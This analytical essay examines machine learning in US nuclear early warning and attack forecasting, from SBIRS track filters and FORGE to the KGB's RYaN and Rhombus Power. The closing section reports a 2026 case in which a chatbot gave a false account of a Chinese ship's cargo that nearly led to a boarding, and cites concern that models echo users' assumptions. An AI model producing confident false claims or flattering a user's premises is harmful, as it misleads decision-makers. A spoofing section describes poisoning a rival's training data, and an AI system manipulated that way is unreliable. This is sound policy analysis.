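In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing a machine-learning filter for the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), a network of American warning satellites. C4ISRNet reported that Space Force staff were tracking thousands of potential missile incidents a month. According to the company's web page *Ground Systems*, the filter learns from an archive of real and false SBIRS tracks and removes 70 per cent of the false ones. Reim puts the figure at 80 per cent. These rates would cut the number of false tracks per real launch from 1,200 to 360 or 240. Most real launches are tests, satellite launches or battlefield missiles, so the filter operates far below the level at which a president would be called.

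John Stengel, a Northrop director, told C4ISRNet that when a track does not look like a missile, the software still shows it to an operator, who decides. This makes the percentages hard to interpret, because the filter saves operators little work if they examine every track it marks as false. It saves a lot if they stop examining those tracks, but then nobody will notice a real missile among them.

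Neither percentage shows how many real missiles the filter would mark as false. Stengel aims for none, but testing can only put an upper limit on the miss rate. If a filter misses none of n real launches, its true miss rate is below 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. A filter that caught all 3,000 launches in a test could still miss 1 in 1,000, and that limit applies only to launches like those tested. Missing one missile in an attack by hundreds would hardly matter, but missing every missile of a particular kind would be dangerous.

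Reim reported that the filter would go into use in 2025. In September of that year the Space Force accepted a much larger upgrade, part of a new ground system called Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE). Space Operations Command, the part of the Space Force that uses it, announced improvements in speed, accuracy and resistance to cyberattack. SciTec (2025), which wrote the data-processing software, went further and described "AI/ML throughout the stack", meaning machine learning at every level of processing, but did not mention Northrop's filter.

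SciTec says FORGE is much more sensitive, so operators can detect fainter missiles sooner and track them for longer. But Stengel had warned that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks. If greater sensitivity multiplied false tracks by five, a filter that removed 80 per cent would leave analysts with as many as before. Schelling worried about this outcome, in which a state uses all of an improvement to react to fainter signals. SciTec also delivers updates continuously, which lets engineers correct errors quickly, but an officer who has learned when to distrust one version may soon be using another.

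The Space Force is introducing FORGE in stages. In *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, Sodders describes its early use at a centre in Colorado that supports regional operations. The 2nd Space Warning Squadron, which keeps the round-the-clock national watch, is due to have it by early 2027. That order makes sense because regional users can better tolerate a new system's mistakes.

### A picture within five seconds

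The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, has issued a request to industry titled *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* for software that would combine radar, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence reports into one picture. The software should separate closely spaced objects even when the data are poor, attribute events to particular actors and keep its models of enemy weapons up to date. New data must reach the display within five seconds, and preferably within two. Bids are due by 24 September 2026.

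Bidders must also supply confidence scores, visible reasoning and a record of where the data came from. That record would let warning officers check the separate sensor feeds, as they did in 1979 and 1980.

Military Times describes the project as help for missile-defence crews, who must decide quickly how to use scarce interceptors. The unit does not mention nuclear warning, but a merged picture of missile threats would also be useful to nuclear warning officers. The unit wants the alerts to work with an analyst in the loop, who must act before anything else happens; with a person on the loop, who supervises and can intervene; or in automated workflows. It also wants direct connections to automated command systems.

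Strategic Command has described a narrower role for AI in its own systems. *Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton* (Cotton, 2025), the commander's annual report to the Senate, divides NC3 into systems that detect, systems that help leaders decide and systems that direct the forces. Cotton wrote that Strategic Command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also wrote that the command needed more data scientists and spoke of bridging a gap towards adopting AI in nuclear systems, which suggests that most of the work still lay ahead. He promised a human in the loop for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or end nuclear use.

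How strict that promise is depends mostly on what "informing" covers. If it covers the tracks that reach an assessment officer, a person has to review what the filter discards. If it covers only the final briefing, software can discard tracks without review and still comply. Other officials have been less strict. The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* reports that Air Force and Space Force officials want people in "or at least on" the loop, but rule out letting a machine decide alone to use nuclear weapons.

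### What a saved minute is worth

Cotton wants NC3 both to speed up decisions and to give presidents more time to make them. Whether faster software does both depends on which steps it shortens. The following timelines are illustrative and assume missiles need five minutes to launch after the order.

| Minutes after the enemy launch | Missile from Russia, 30-minute flight | Missile from a nearby submarine, 15-minute flight |
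|---|---|---|
| Satellites report the launch | 3 | 3 |
| Radars can first see the missile | 10 | 5 |
| Radars confirm the attack | 15 | 8 |
| Officers have briefed the leader | 18 | 10 |
| Last moment to order a launch before impact | 25 | 10 |
| Time left to decide | 7 minutes | None |

Better software might speed up the satellite report by a minute. For a missile launched from Russia, this would give the leader almost no extra time after confirmation, because the radars still could not detect it until minute 10. But officers could contact the leader sooner and tell radar crews where to look.

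If confirmation comes two minutes sooner after the first radar sighting, the leader has nine minutes to decide instead of seven for the missile from Russia, and two minutes instead of none for the submarine's missile. Cutting the display delay from five seconds to two adds less than 1 per cent to the seven minutes. The faster display makes more sense for crews aiming interceptors at fast-moving missiles.

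Extra time helps most when it lets new evidence arrive before the deadline. In the year-long crisis imagined earlier, a satellite alarm alone had a 9 per cent chance of being real. Radar confirmation raised this to 91 per cent, and a negative result would lower it to about zero. If the radar result would otherwise arrive just after the deadline, saving two minutes can stop the leader from retaliating for an attack that does not exist. Two more minutes after the radar result give the leader time to think or call the other side, but they add less evidence.

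Faster warning does not give a leader more time to decide if the deadline also moves earlier. A government could set a limit earlier than minute 25, perhaps to protect its silos from submarine missiles that might arrive first. If officers brief the leader at minute 16 instead of 18 but want an answer by minute 23 instead of 25, the leader still has seven minutes, and any launch in response comes two minutes sooner. Faster satellite reports also create a temptation to seek a decision before radars can detect the attack. Governments could guard against both risks by requiring in their procedures that any time saved be spent checking the evidence.

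### Training for an attack that has never happened

Warning satellites record many real launches. In April 2026 General Stephen Whiting, head of US Space Command, said that American systems were detecting Iranian missile launches and passing the information to troops and national leaders, according to *No one can hear you screen* (Combs, 2026). Engineers therefore have real examples from which software can learn to recognise a rocket plume, but none of a large nuclear attack on the United States.

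A large missile attack could differ from the archived launches. Hundreds of plumes might overlap, some satellites might be blinded and some radars destroyed, and nuclear explosions could brighten the background. Developers can simulate these conditions, but only as they imagine them. A Soviet simulator built before September 1983 would probably have left out the reflected sunlight that caused that month's false alarm, and a test on data from the same simulator would not have revealed the omission.

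The Defense Innovation Unit favours bidders who can use synthetic data and test their models against representative operational cases. It requires all bidders to document how they generated their data. Testing and documentation are sensible safeguards, but somebody still has to guess which cases are representative of a nuclear attack.

Real archives have gaps too. Stengel said that when a country modifies a missile or introduces a new one, engineers have to add it to the training scenarios. Until they do, the filter has to classify it by its resemblance to older weapons. An unfamiliar launch site or flight path causes the same problem. A safer filter would refer anything unlike its training data to a person, but this would mean more false tracks.

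### Fooling the sensors

Spoofing means deliberately feeding a sensor or its software a misleading signal. An enemy could try to hide a real attack or fake one. Hiding an attack is more useful to a state that plans to strike first. If that state learned which tracks a filter rejects, it could try to make its missiles produce similar tracks. It could also influence the training data by repeatedly testing missiles on odd but harmless paths, which might teach a rival's software, and the analysts who label its data, to treat such paths as unimportant.

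A nuclear state would have little reason to fake an attack that appeared to be its own, since the victim might retaliate. A third party that wanted two enemies to fight would have more reason, and so would a state that hoped to flood a warning system with false alarms until its operators stopped trusting it. Either could use decoy rockets or break into the network and insert false data. Inserting false data needs no heat source for sensors to detect. Test data accidentally produced much the same effect in 1979.

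The American rule requiring confirmation from a different kind of sensor makes it much harder to deceive the warning system through its infrared data. A false plume gives radar no warheads to detect, and a missile that an infrared filter misses must still cross the radar's field of view. But if a single program merges the infrared and radar data before anyone sees them, an intruder may need to corrupt only that program. Sodders quotes an officer who looks forward to using FORGE to match a satellite sighting with information from ground radar. This should improve tracking, provided that warning officers can still see each sensor's data separately.

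Spoofing is more likely in a conventional war, where an enemy might use decoys to make the defender waste missile-defence interceptors. False tracks from the decoys would also enter the nuclear warning system, because the same satellites serve both missile defence and nuclear warning.

### When conventional war reaches the warning satellites

*Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) uses "entanglement" for the ways nuclear and conventional forces and their command systems overlap. American warning satellites detect nuclear attacks and trigger defences against conventional missiles. According to Hayes, attack warning and missile defence are both primary missions of the upgraded radars in Greenland, California and Britain.

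An enemy in a conventional war has a reason to attack US missile-warning satellites and radars. If American defences in Asia were shooting down China's conventional missiles, China might disable the satellites to get more missiles through. In *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review*, Acton (2018) notes that some Chinese strategists advocate such attacks and that the United States expected to rely on just six warning satellites after retiring its older ones. In a 2017 volume from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Russian experts wrote that strikes on the radars in Britain, Greenland and Alaska would be feasible but might escalate the war.

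Acton and colleagues describe two ways the United States might overreact to an attack on the satellites. The first, which they call "misinterpreted warning," is that leaders might mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear strike. The second is that leaders might expect no nuclear attack yet but fear losing the ability to find and destroy the enemy's nuclear missiles if an attack came later, and so feel pressure to act before this "damage-limitation window" closed. In 2018 the US government added to the danger by threatening possible nuclear retaliation for attacks on warning systems. Acton considered the threat disproportionate and not very credible.

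An example with invented numbers shows why it matters to know whether warning satellites also guide missile defences. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an enemy in a conventional war is preparing a nuclear strike, and a 90 per cent chance that it would blind the satellites first if it were. If the satellites serve only nuclear warning, an enemy planning no nuclear strike has little reason to attack them, so suppose the chance that it would is 5 per cent. An attack on the satellites then raises the chance that a nuclear strike is coming from 10 to 67 per cent. If the satellites also guide missile defences, the chance of a purely conventional attack on them might be 60 per cent, and an attack would raise the chance of a nuclear strike to only 14 per cent.

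Entanglement thus makes attacks on warning satellites more common but less alarming to anyone who understands the reason for them. If a leader still assumes that the satellites serve only nuclear warning, the chance of an attack that the leader mistakes for preparation for a nuclear strike rises in this example from 4.5 to 54 per cent. Acton and colleagues list raising leaders' awareness as their first remedy, and these numbers support that choice. However, awareness does not restore the lost satellites, and a government with fewer sensors is more exposed to the next false alarm.

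The 2026 war between the United States and Iran showed that attacks on such equipment are a practical concern. Whiting said that key radars had been hit (Novelly, 2026, *Iran war reveals protection of space assets on bases has to 'evolve'*). Washington had no reason to see the strikes as preparation for a nuclear attack, because Iran has no nuclear weapons, but it could have seen similar strikes by Russia or China that way.

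Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, argued that making warning systems more useful in conventional operations also gives enemies more reason to attack them. Machine learning adds to that usefulness when it extracts a launch point from the data that warned of the launch. Townhall's *The Democrats Laughed at Space Force. They're Not Laughing Anymore* (2026) quotes Brent Ziarnick, a retired Air Force officer, who said that infrared satellites can pinpoint Iranian launchers. Townhall is a partisan outlet and gives no measure of accuracy, but tracing a launch is simple in principle, since software can follow a rocket's path back to where it started. The method helps most against launchers that can reload, whereas a disarming strike has to find launchers before they fire, when there is no plume to trace.

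### More satellites and what a rival can see

In 2018, Acton favored putting 20 or 30 small warning sensors on satellites built for other purposes, so that an enemy would gain little by destroying a few. He wrote that separating nuclear from conventional warning would be expensive and might not work, because some missiles can carry either kind of warhead and look the same in flight either way.

The Space Force is moving towards larger numbers of satellites, though not quite in the way he proposed. It plans groups of satellites in low and medium orbits that can track missiles after their engines stop, including hypersonic gliders that ground radars would detect late. It is also replacing its large warning satellites, but by June 2025 the first launch had slipped to 2026 (Albon, 2025, *Space Force's first next-gen missile warning launch pushed to 2026*). In February 2026 the Defense Innovation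 Unit asked for cheap sensors that could track missiles and tell decoys from real threats, and planned to demonstrate them in orbit within two years (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Pentagon's Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors*).

Losing one satellite matters less in a large group than in a small one, so an enemy has less reason to attack any of them. But the new satellites are also more entangled with conventional warfare. Northrop Grumman says that the 36 communications satellites it is building for one of these networks will support missile warning, missile tracking and the targeting of objects beyond the line of sight. Large groups also depend on software to combine their data. The FORGE ground system will centrally process data that separate systems used to handle, so an enemy might launch a cyberattack on it instead of attacking the satellites. Acton and colleagues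 warn that a country that finds code planted only to collect intelligence could mistake it for a weapon meant to disable its nuclear command.

Rivals can follow the satellites' orbits, photograph the radars, record their signals and read the Pentagon's published requests to industry. But they can't see which tracks a filter discards, whether a person checks them or whether the data also go to the people who choose targets. A Chinese planner who reads that American software will feed missile data to automated command systems has to guess which systems those are. If the planner assumes they include targeting, he or she will expect China to lose more by waiting, even if the software is used only for warning.

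## Forecasting an attack before launch, from the KGB's RYaN to commercial prediction software

Satellites and radars can detect a missile only after it has been launched. A government that wants days of warning instead of minutes needs strategic warning, which means judging from an enemy's preparations whether an attack is coming. In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, tried to do this with a computer model and a long list of signs for its officers abroad to watch for. The project was called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". American companies now sell prediction software to the armed forces. They have much better computers and far more data than the KGB had, but they face some of the same difficulties.

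### A score for the balance of power

Most public knowledge of the computer model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a secret report that the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wrote in 1990 and the US government partly declassified in 2015. According to the board, the KGB developed the model in the 1970s and put it into use in 1979. It contained 40,000 weighted items of data on military, economic and political strength. About 200 employees kept it up to date, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the Soviet budget and labour force. The board never saw the items, but it had heard that the designers chose factors they considered decisive in the Second World War.

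The model expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. KGB experts believed the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike at 60 percent, and preferred 70. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. Below 40, KGB and military leaders would tell the political leadership that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The report also contains a statement that the Soviet Union would attack within weeks of the score falling below 40, but censors removed the words that would identify its source. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, reportedly received the results monthly, but the board found no evidence that the Politburo had made any plans based on them.

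The score was a ratio of national power, not a probability of attack. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might strike if it became much stronger than the Soviet Union, so they treated Soviet weakness as a sign of American intentions. This makes some sense, since a country that expects to lose less by striking first has a lower threshold for doing so, in Ellsberg's sense. But its leaders still have little reason to strike if they think the enemy will not attack, and the ratio does not measure that belief.

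The score was also a poor guide to whether Soviet nuclear forces would survive an attack, because a recession could have lowered it without endangering any submarines. The Soviet Union did have reason to worry about its forces. Only 15 to 18 per cent of its missile submarines were normally at sea, and no bombers stood ready for immediate take-off. American simulations suggested that after a surprise attack it could deliver only about 1,500 of the 6,100 warheads that its war aims required, though these would still have been enough to devastate the United States. An article from the CIA's journal, published by the National Security Archive, called Soviet fears of a first strike exaggerated but "scarcely insane".

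### Reports that Moscow wanted

The other half of RYaN was a network of people. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, who ran the KGB and became Soviet leader the following year, told its senior officers that the new American administration was preparing for war. The KGB then ordered its offices abroad to look for signs of a surprise attack. From February 1983 the London office and others in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing.

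*Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, presents translated files from the Stasi, the East German security ministry, which worked on RYaN with the KGB. The KGB's catalogue grew to 292 indicators. Some were sensible, such as activity around the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war. Others included the White House car park, stocks in blood banks and the mass slaughter of cattle. According to the advisory board, KGB officers in the United States were also supposed to follow the movement of gold, jewellery and rare paintings. Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer, points out that many of these signs suited an age when countries needed time to mobilise. A third of American strategic nuclear forces were on permanent alert and could have attacked without mobilising first.

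The reporting rules made RYaN's results more alarming. According to the board, none of the London officers who focused on RYaN believed an attack was near, and two complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They thought their office was partly to blame, because it had sent alarmist reports to satisfy headquarters. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, called this a vicious circle, in which officers reported alarming things they did not believe, and Moscow became frightened and asked for more.

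The problem gets worse if headquarters counts several reports of one event as separate evidence. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1 per cent, and an alert at American bases is twice as likely when an attack is coming as when one is not. Learning of the alert should raise the chance to about 2 per cent. If ten KGB offices report the same alert and headquarters treats each report as independent, it will put the chance at about 91 per cent. Software that reads news, satellite images and social media can make this mistake much faster, because thousands of items may stem from one rumour or one military exercise.

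In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, told his East German counterpart Markus Wolf that RYaN's indicators needed revision, and worried about being deceived. Two years later the Stasi reported that it covered 226 of the 292 indicators, or 77 per cent, "to varying degree". Fischer found no numerical weights for the indicators in the East German files, and no threshold for how many positive signs would have meant war. The 40,000 weighted items probably belonged only to the model of national power. If so, the KGB could calculate slow changes in that power to the nearest per cent, but had no agreed way to judge whether a sign such as a full car park pointed to an attack.

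### The exercise of November 1983

From 7 to 11 November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. That year they tested new procedures and moved imaginary forces through every stage of alert. Gordievsky said that on 8 or 9 November Moscow sent its offices in Western Europe an urgent telegram that reported an alert at American bases and implied that the countdown to a first strike might have begun. The advisory board reports that Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, that helicopters carried nuclear weapons out of storage, and that Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions. The board concluded that Soviet military leaders may have seriously feared an attack under cover of the exercise, but found it hard to judge how worried they were.

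Others went further and wrote that RYaN had brought the world close to nuclear war. Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), disputes this using East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet records. RYaN was still a research project. A month before the exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told the Stasi that the fundamental decisions about it had yet to be made, and the list of indicators was not final until 1986. Warsaw Pact intelligence services knew the script of the exercise in advance. A Stasi spy at NATO headquarters saw no preparations for war, and Soviet officers who listened to NATO's nuclear-release circuits believed they would recognise a real order. The Politburo discussed domestic business when it met on 15 November. In September the Soviet General Staff had also accepted Petrov's judgement that the satellite alarm was false, which suggests that it did not expect an attack.

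When the alert ended also bears on whether Soviet fear was real. Miles writes that the Warsaw Pact lifted it on 9 November, just as the exercise moved on to simulated nuclear strikes and a hidden attack would have been most likely. The board says that Soviet aircraft stood by until 10 November and that the alert was over by the 11th, which is more consistent with real fear.

The decisive documents are unavailable. The KGB's archives remain closed, no RYaN report from that month has come to light, and censors removed much of the board's evidence on Soviet forces. Many of Miles's witnesses were former Soviet officials who spoke years later and had reasons to present themselves as calm. But the only direct link between RYaN and Able Archer is Gordievsky's memory of a telegram that historians have not found. Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, reviewed the Stasi reports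 and considers the idea that RYaN was central to the crisis "probably wrong". Fischer has also become more cautious. He concluded in the CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997) that the war scare was real, but wrote in a later essay that the fear of war was real even if the threat was not.

Most likely, some Soviet units took real precautions and the KGB looked hard for signs of an attack, but no forecast from RYaN brought the leadership close to a first strike. Andropov does not seem to have trusted any single assessment of American intentions. In 1981 he told the East German security minister that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one, though he added that he might be wrong.

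### Rhombus Power's record

Rhombus Power, an American company, sells AI prediction tools to governments. It has a $200 million contract with the US Air Force for a platform to support strategic decisions, according to The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*. Stanley McChrystal, the retired general who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, is one of its advisers. The article reports that the company's main product, Ambient, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which about 25,000 (78 per cent) were accurate. It does not say who scored them or what counted as accurate, and the figures presumably come from the company.

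Other claims about Rhombus are just as hard to check. Its officials told Politico that during a confrontation between India and Pakistan it had spotted activity at bases in Pakistan that might wrongly have looked like nuclear escalation, and that this had helped calm the two sides. That account comes only from the company. McChrystal has written that Rhombus predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine better than the American security agencies did, but he has an interest in the company's success, and the US government had publicly warned of the invasion for weeks. In 2024 the trade publication Carrier Management reported that Rhombus tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client.

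The Pakistani claim is worth taking seriously as an idea, because stopping a war by lowering a leader's estimate of the danger is about the best thing such software could do. To know whether this forecast did that, an outsider would have to find out what Indian or American officials believed before they saw the analysis, and whether they would have acted on those beliefs.

Even if an independent auditor had confirmed the 78 per cent, it would be weak evidence of an ability to forecast nuclear attack, because an accuracy score depends on how hard the questions were. North Korea carried out more than 272 missile launches between 2012 and 2025, according to RAND. If each had fallen on a different day, there would have been a launch on about 5 per cent of days. Someone who predicted every day that there would be no launch the next day would have been right about 95 per cent of the time without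 ever warning of one, and the same daily prediction about nuclear attack would have been right every time since August 1945.

Errors on rare questions also barely affect average accuracy. If ten of the 32,000 predictions had concerned a nuclear attack, getting all ten wrong would have lowered the overall accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points. If the software wrongly predicted an attack on 22 of every 100 quiet days, it would give about 80 false alarms a year, and practically none of its warnings would be real, as with satellite alarms. A buyer would need to know how often the software missed real events, how often it gave false alarms, how far ahead it gave warning and whether its confidence scores were accurate.

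North Korea launches missiles often enough to test these forecasting methods, and software can learn what a launch site looks like in the days before a missile test. But crews would move launchers and ready missiles before either a test or an attack, and the difference may be an order that no satellite can photograph. Forecasts of an attack can be impossible to score even afterwards, because if a government acts on the warning and no attack comes, either the forecast was wrong or the response prevented the attack.

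### Stopping missiles on the ground

"Left of launch" is the US military's term for stopping an enemy missile before its crew can fire it, by cyber means, sabotage or attack, all of which fall to the left of the launch on a timeline. In November 2014 Raymond Odierno and Jonathan Greenert, the four-star heads of the US Army and Navy, sent the defence secretary a memo questioning the existing approach to missile defence. CSIS, a Washington think tank, calls it the "eight-star memo". Karako, in *The Missile Defeat Review in Context*, quotes their call for something "more sustainable and cost effective", which would include left-of-launch and other "non-kinetic" methods, which disable a missile without hitting it. Coyle (2015), in *A New Approach to Missile Defense*, praised the memo's candour.

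The two chiefs' problem was that an enemy can fire more missiles than a defender has interceptors. The Atlantic Council's *Left of Launch* (2017) concluded that the United States should therefore attack launchers and their supporting facilities before the missiles could take off. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, a campaign group that supported the strategy in the chiefs' memo, openly described it as "based on a preemptive strike".

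The Department of Defense's *Declaratory Policy, Concept of Operations, and Employment Guidelines for Left-of-Launch Capability* (2017) explains the official policy to Congress. The United States reserves the right to act against missiles before they are launched, whether or not a war has begun. Action before a war that amounted to a use of force would probably need the president's approval, as self-defence against an imminent attack. Officials would judge whether an attack is imminent by considering how probable it is, how much harm it would do, and whether waiting would make them miss a limited "window of opportunity" to prevent it.

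Prediction companies offer to estimate how likely an attack is and when it would come. A forecast of a 60 per cent chance of launch in the next two days could support both the legal and the military case for striking first. The unclassified policy sets no minimum probability.

The 2019 Missile Defense Review combined these ideas. According to the Department of Defense's *MDR Fact Sheet* (2019), the United States would counter missiles through deterrence, active defences such as interceptors, passive defences such as hardened shelters, and "attack operations". The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the 2019 Missile Defense Review* noted that the review introduced no major new systems, but warned against treating it as a simple continuation of earlier policy.

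It is unclear how well these methods work. The New Republic writes that they proved effective against North Korean missile tests during Barack Obama's presidency. But new missiles often fail without sabotage, and outsiders cannot easily tell sabotage from a manufacturing defect.

### When a forecast becomes a reason to strike

Laura Grego, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, objected in 2019 that the review put attack operations on an equal footing with interceptors and passive defences. She called the result "a kinetic version of left of launch", and The New Republic describes it as a first-strike capability. Grego also expected Russia and China to reject the American claim that such systems are defensive. Her criticism concerned weapons and policy, but the magazine extends it to AI. It raises the concern that software which predicts a launch will make strikes on nuclear forces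 easier to justify, because attacking first will look like defence.

In Ellsberg's terms, a forecast can raise p, the estimated chance of an enemy attack, while left-of-launch weapons lower F, the harm a country expects to suffer if it strikes first. Together they can give a leader a reason to strike when neither would alone.

A forecast of attack may also be based on precautions that the other side took out of fear. The advisory board noted that the secret Soviet measures of November 1983 were consistent with preparations for a surprise attack, but equally consistent with an effort to keep a minimum ability to retaliate without provoking anyone. Similarly, the KGB knew that NATO's crisis procedures existed to warn of a Soviet attack, but decided that NATO could also use them to launch an attack of its own. If both sides had software that counted such signs, each side's precautions would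 raise the other's forecast, and each would then take more precautions.

A warning that an enemy is about to disperse its missiles is a particular problem because it creates pressure to attack before they leave their bases and become harder to destroy. That pressure exists even if the crews are only moving to safety.

Defenders of prediction can reply that earlier warning gives leaders options besides launching. A leader with ten minutes can only launch or wait, but one with three days can also send submarines to sea, disperse bombers, call the adversary's leaders or cancel a military exercise that is frightening them. The first two steps protect the country's means of retaliation, which makes waiting less dangerous.

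The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 partly supports this argument. American aircraft photographed the Soviet missiles in Cuba early enough for President John F. Kennedy to deliberate for days. His military chiefs pressed for bombing during that time, but he arranged a blockade and then a deal. Able Archer is a better example of reassurance. According to Miles, the White House knew Moscow was nervous, and kept President Ronald Reagan and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of the exercise to show it was only a rehearsal. When Soviet units went on alert, Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, advised against matching them. A week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that somebody ought to tell the Soviets that no one intended to attack them.

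Shanahan (2025), a retired general who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, accepts in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI could improve warning and awareness. But he thinks software that continuously tracked another state's nuclear forces would strengthen the incentive to strike first, and he worries that AI will give leaders false confidence in what they know.

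Whether a forecast of attack tempts a leader to strike first probably depends most on the size of the opponent's arsenal. Neither the United States nor Russia could expect to destroy all of the other's missiles on the ground, so a leader in either country who received such a forecast would do better to disperse forces and call the other government. Against a small force such as North Korea's, an American president might believe that a strike would work. North Korea's leaders know this, which gives them a reason to fire early if they think the United States expects a launch. A conventional war already under way makes a strike more tempting, because attacking the missiles would no longer start a war.

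The precautions available to a country also matter. Submarines are safer once they leave port, and although a rival will notice them leaving, in some cases they could already have fired from port. A country that stores its warheads apart from its missiles, as China and India typically do, may have to put them together before it can disperse a usable force. Assembling and dispersing the weapons protects them but also brings them closer to launch, so it would be reasonable for a rival's software to count this as preparation for an attack.

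Governments can change how a forecast is presented to the leader. In 1984 American intelligence estimates stated flatly that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of war. The advisory board thought that analysts should have set out several explanations of Soviet behaviour, given each a rough probability, and described the harm that could follow from wrongly rejecting it. Even if genuine Soviet fear had seemed unlikely, the danger of overlooking it would have justified more care with exercises. A modern system could likewise report a 40 per cent chance that the enemy is preparing an attack and a 60 per cent chance that it is protecting itself from one. That would give a leader more reason to call the other side than a red light marked "attack likely" would. But wrongly dismissing a real attack is dangerous too, and a government that expects to lose its whole deterrent to a first strike may decide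 to attack on the same two numbers.

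## The false AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship in 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US commanders received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. They prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were already in the air when officials checked the report more closely and found that it was wrong and that an analyst had used a chatbot to help produce it. Katie Bo Lillis and Zachary Cohen of CNN revealed the incident on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026).

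### From a cargo manifest to a boarding party

The analyst worked for a special operations command and was looking at intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. According to Ynet, an Israeli news site retelling CNN's account, the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

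Commanders treated the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Officials found the error shortly before the planned boarding and called it off, and the ship continued its voyage.

The story rests on anonymous sources. According to the passages of CNN's article quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), four people described the plans to intercept the ship, two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said that aircraft were in the air. This is fairly good evidence that the military planned an interception, though the four may have heard parts of the story from each other. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is the opinion of one of them. A boarding would have caused a serious dispute with China, but Beijing might have done no more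 than protest.

Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* notes that neither the ship's name nor the exact date is public. CNN could not find out what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Accounts differ on how the secret material got into the chatbot. Most say that the chatbot combined the sources, but The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst supplied both the secret and the public information. An ordinary commercial chatbot cannot search classified databases, so if the analyst used one, the analyst must have pasted secrets into it. A government tool might have searched the files itself, in which case the analyst may never have seen the passages behind its answer.

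GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, opened in December 2025, and more than 1.3 million people used it within five months, according to TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*. The Pentagon advertised it for research and for formatting documents, the two things the analyst did, but The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* says it is unclear whether the analyst used it. A former senior official told CNN that internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", Hindustan Times reports. If so, government and commercial chatbots differ mainly in which files they can access, and both would make similar mistakes.

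The Pentagon and the Hawaii command did not answer CNN's requests for comment. Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then asked for investigations by inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* quotes their letter, which also covers a strike in the Iranian town of Minab. The senators asked whether the military has kept other failures quiet. They wrote that no intelligence report sent out should contain AI-generated errors, especially if it might lead to action against "a nuclear-armed adversary". No rule can guarantee that, but better checks could have stopped this error much earlier.

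### Four chances to catch the error

The analyst could have checked the chatbot's answer against the manifest and the intercepts. Most accounts call the error a hallucination, a false statement that a language model presents as fact. If the chatbot invented an item of cargo, the manifest would have exposed the error. But this check would not have exposed a bad inference from genuine documents. Vacuum pumps and high-strength aluminium, for example, are useful for enriching uranium but also have many ordinary uses. A chatbot may correctly say that such a cargo could serve a weapons programme, but the analyst still has to ask how often ships carry the same goods for innocent reasons.

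The wording of a question can make this worse. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo warns in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?* (2026) that AI may repeat leaders' own assumptions to them "with the authority of objective analysis". In a war over Iran's nuclear programme, an analyst had good reason to wonder about nuclear cargo, and a language model tends to give answers that fit the assumptions in a question.

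Marking the AI-written parts would have given the next reader a reason to check them. American intelligence agencies thought generative AI should be treated like a "crazy, drunk friend", according to the headline of Fortune's *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (2024). Readers can be that cautious only if they know AI produced the claim. A general label would soon lose its effect, though, because analysts who use AI for spelling and layout would have to put it on nearly everything. It would be more useful to mark whether each important claim was reported by a source, inferred by the analyst or inferred by software. Officials told CNN that the military and the intelligence agencies have no common rules for verifying AI output before acting on it.

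A second agency could have looked for independent evidence, such as shipping records or satellite images of the port where the ship loaded. It would have had to do this without asking the same model the same question. HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises Yarhi-Milo's worry about "synthetic consensus", in which several agencies seem to agree independently but have all used similar models and overlapping data. Two missile classifiers can share a mistake in the same way if they learned from the same simulations. Boarding the ship would have shown whether the report was true, but it was also the act most likely to provoke China.

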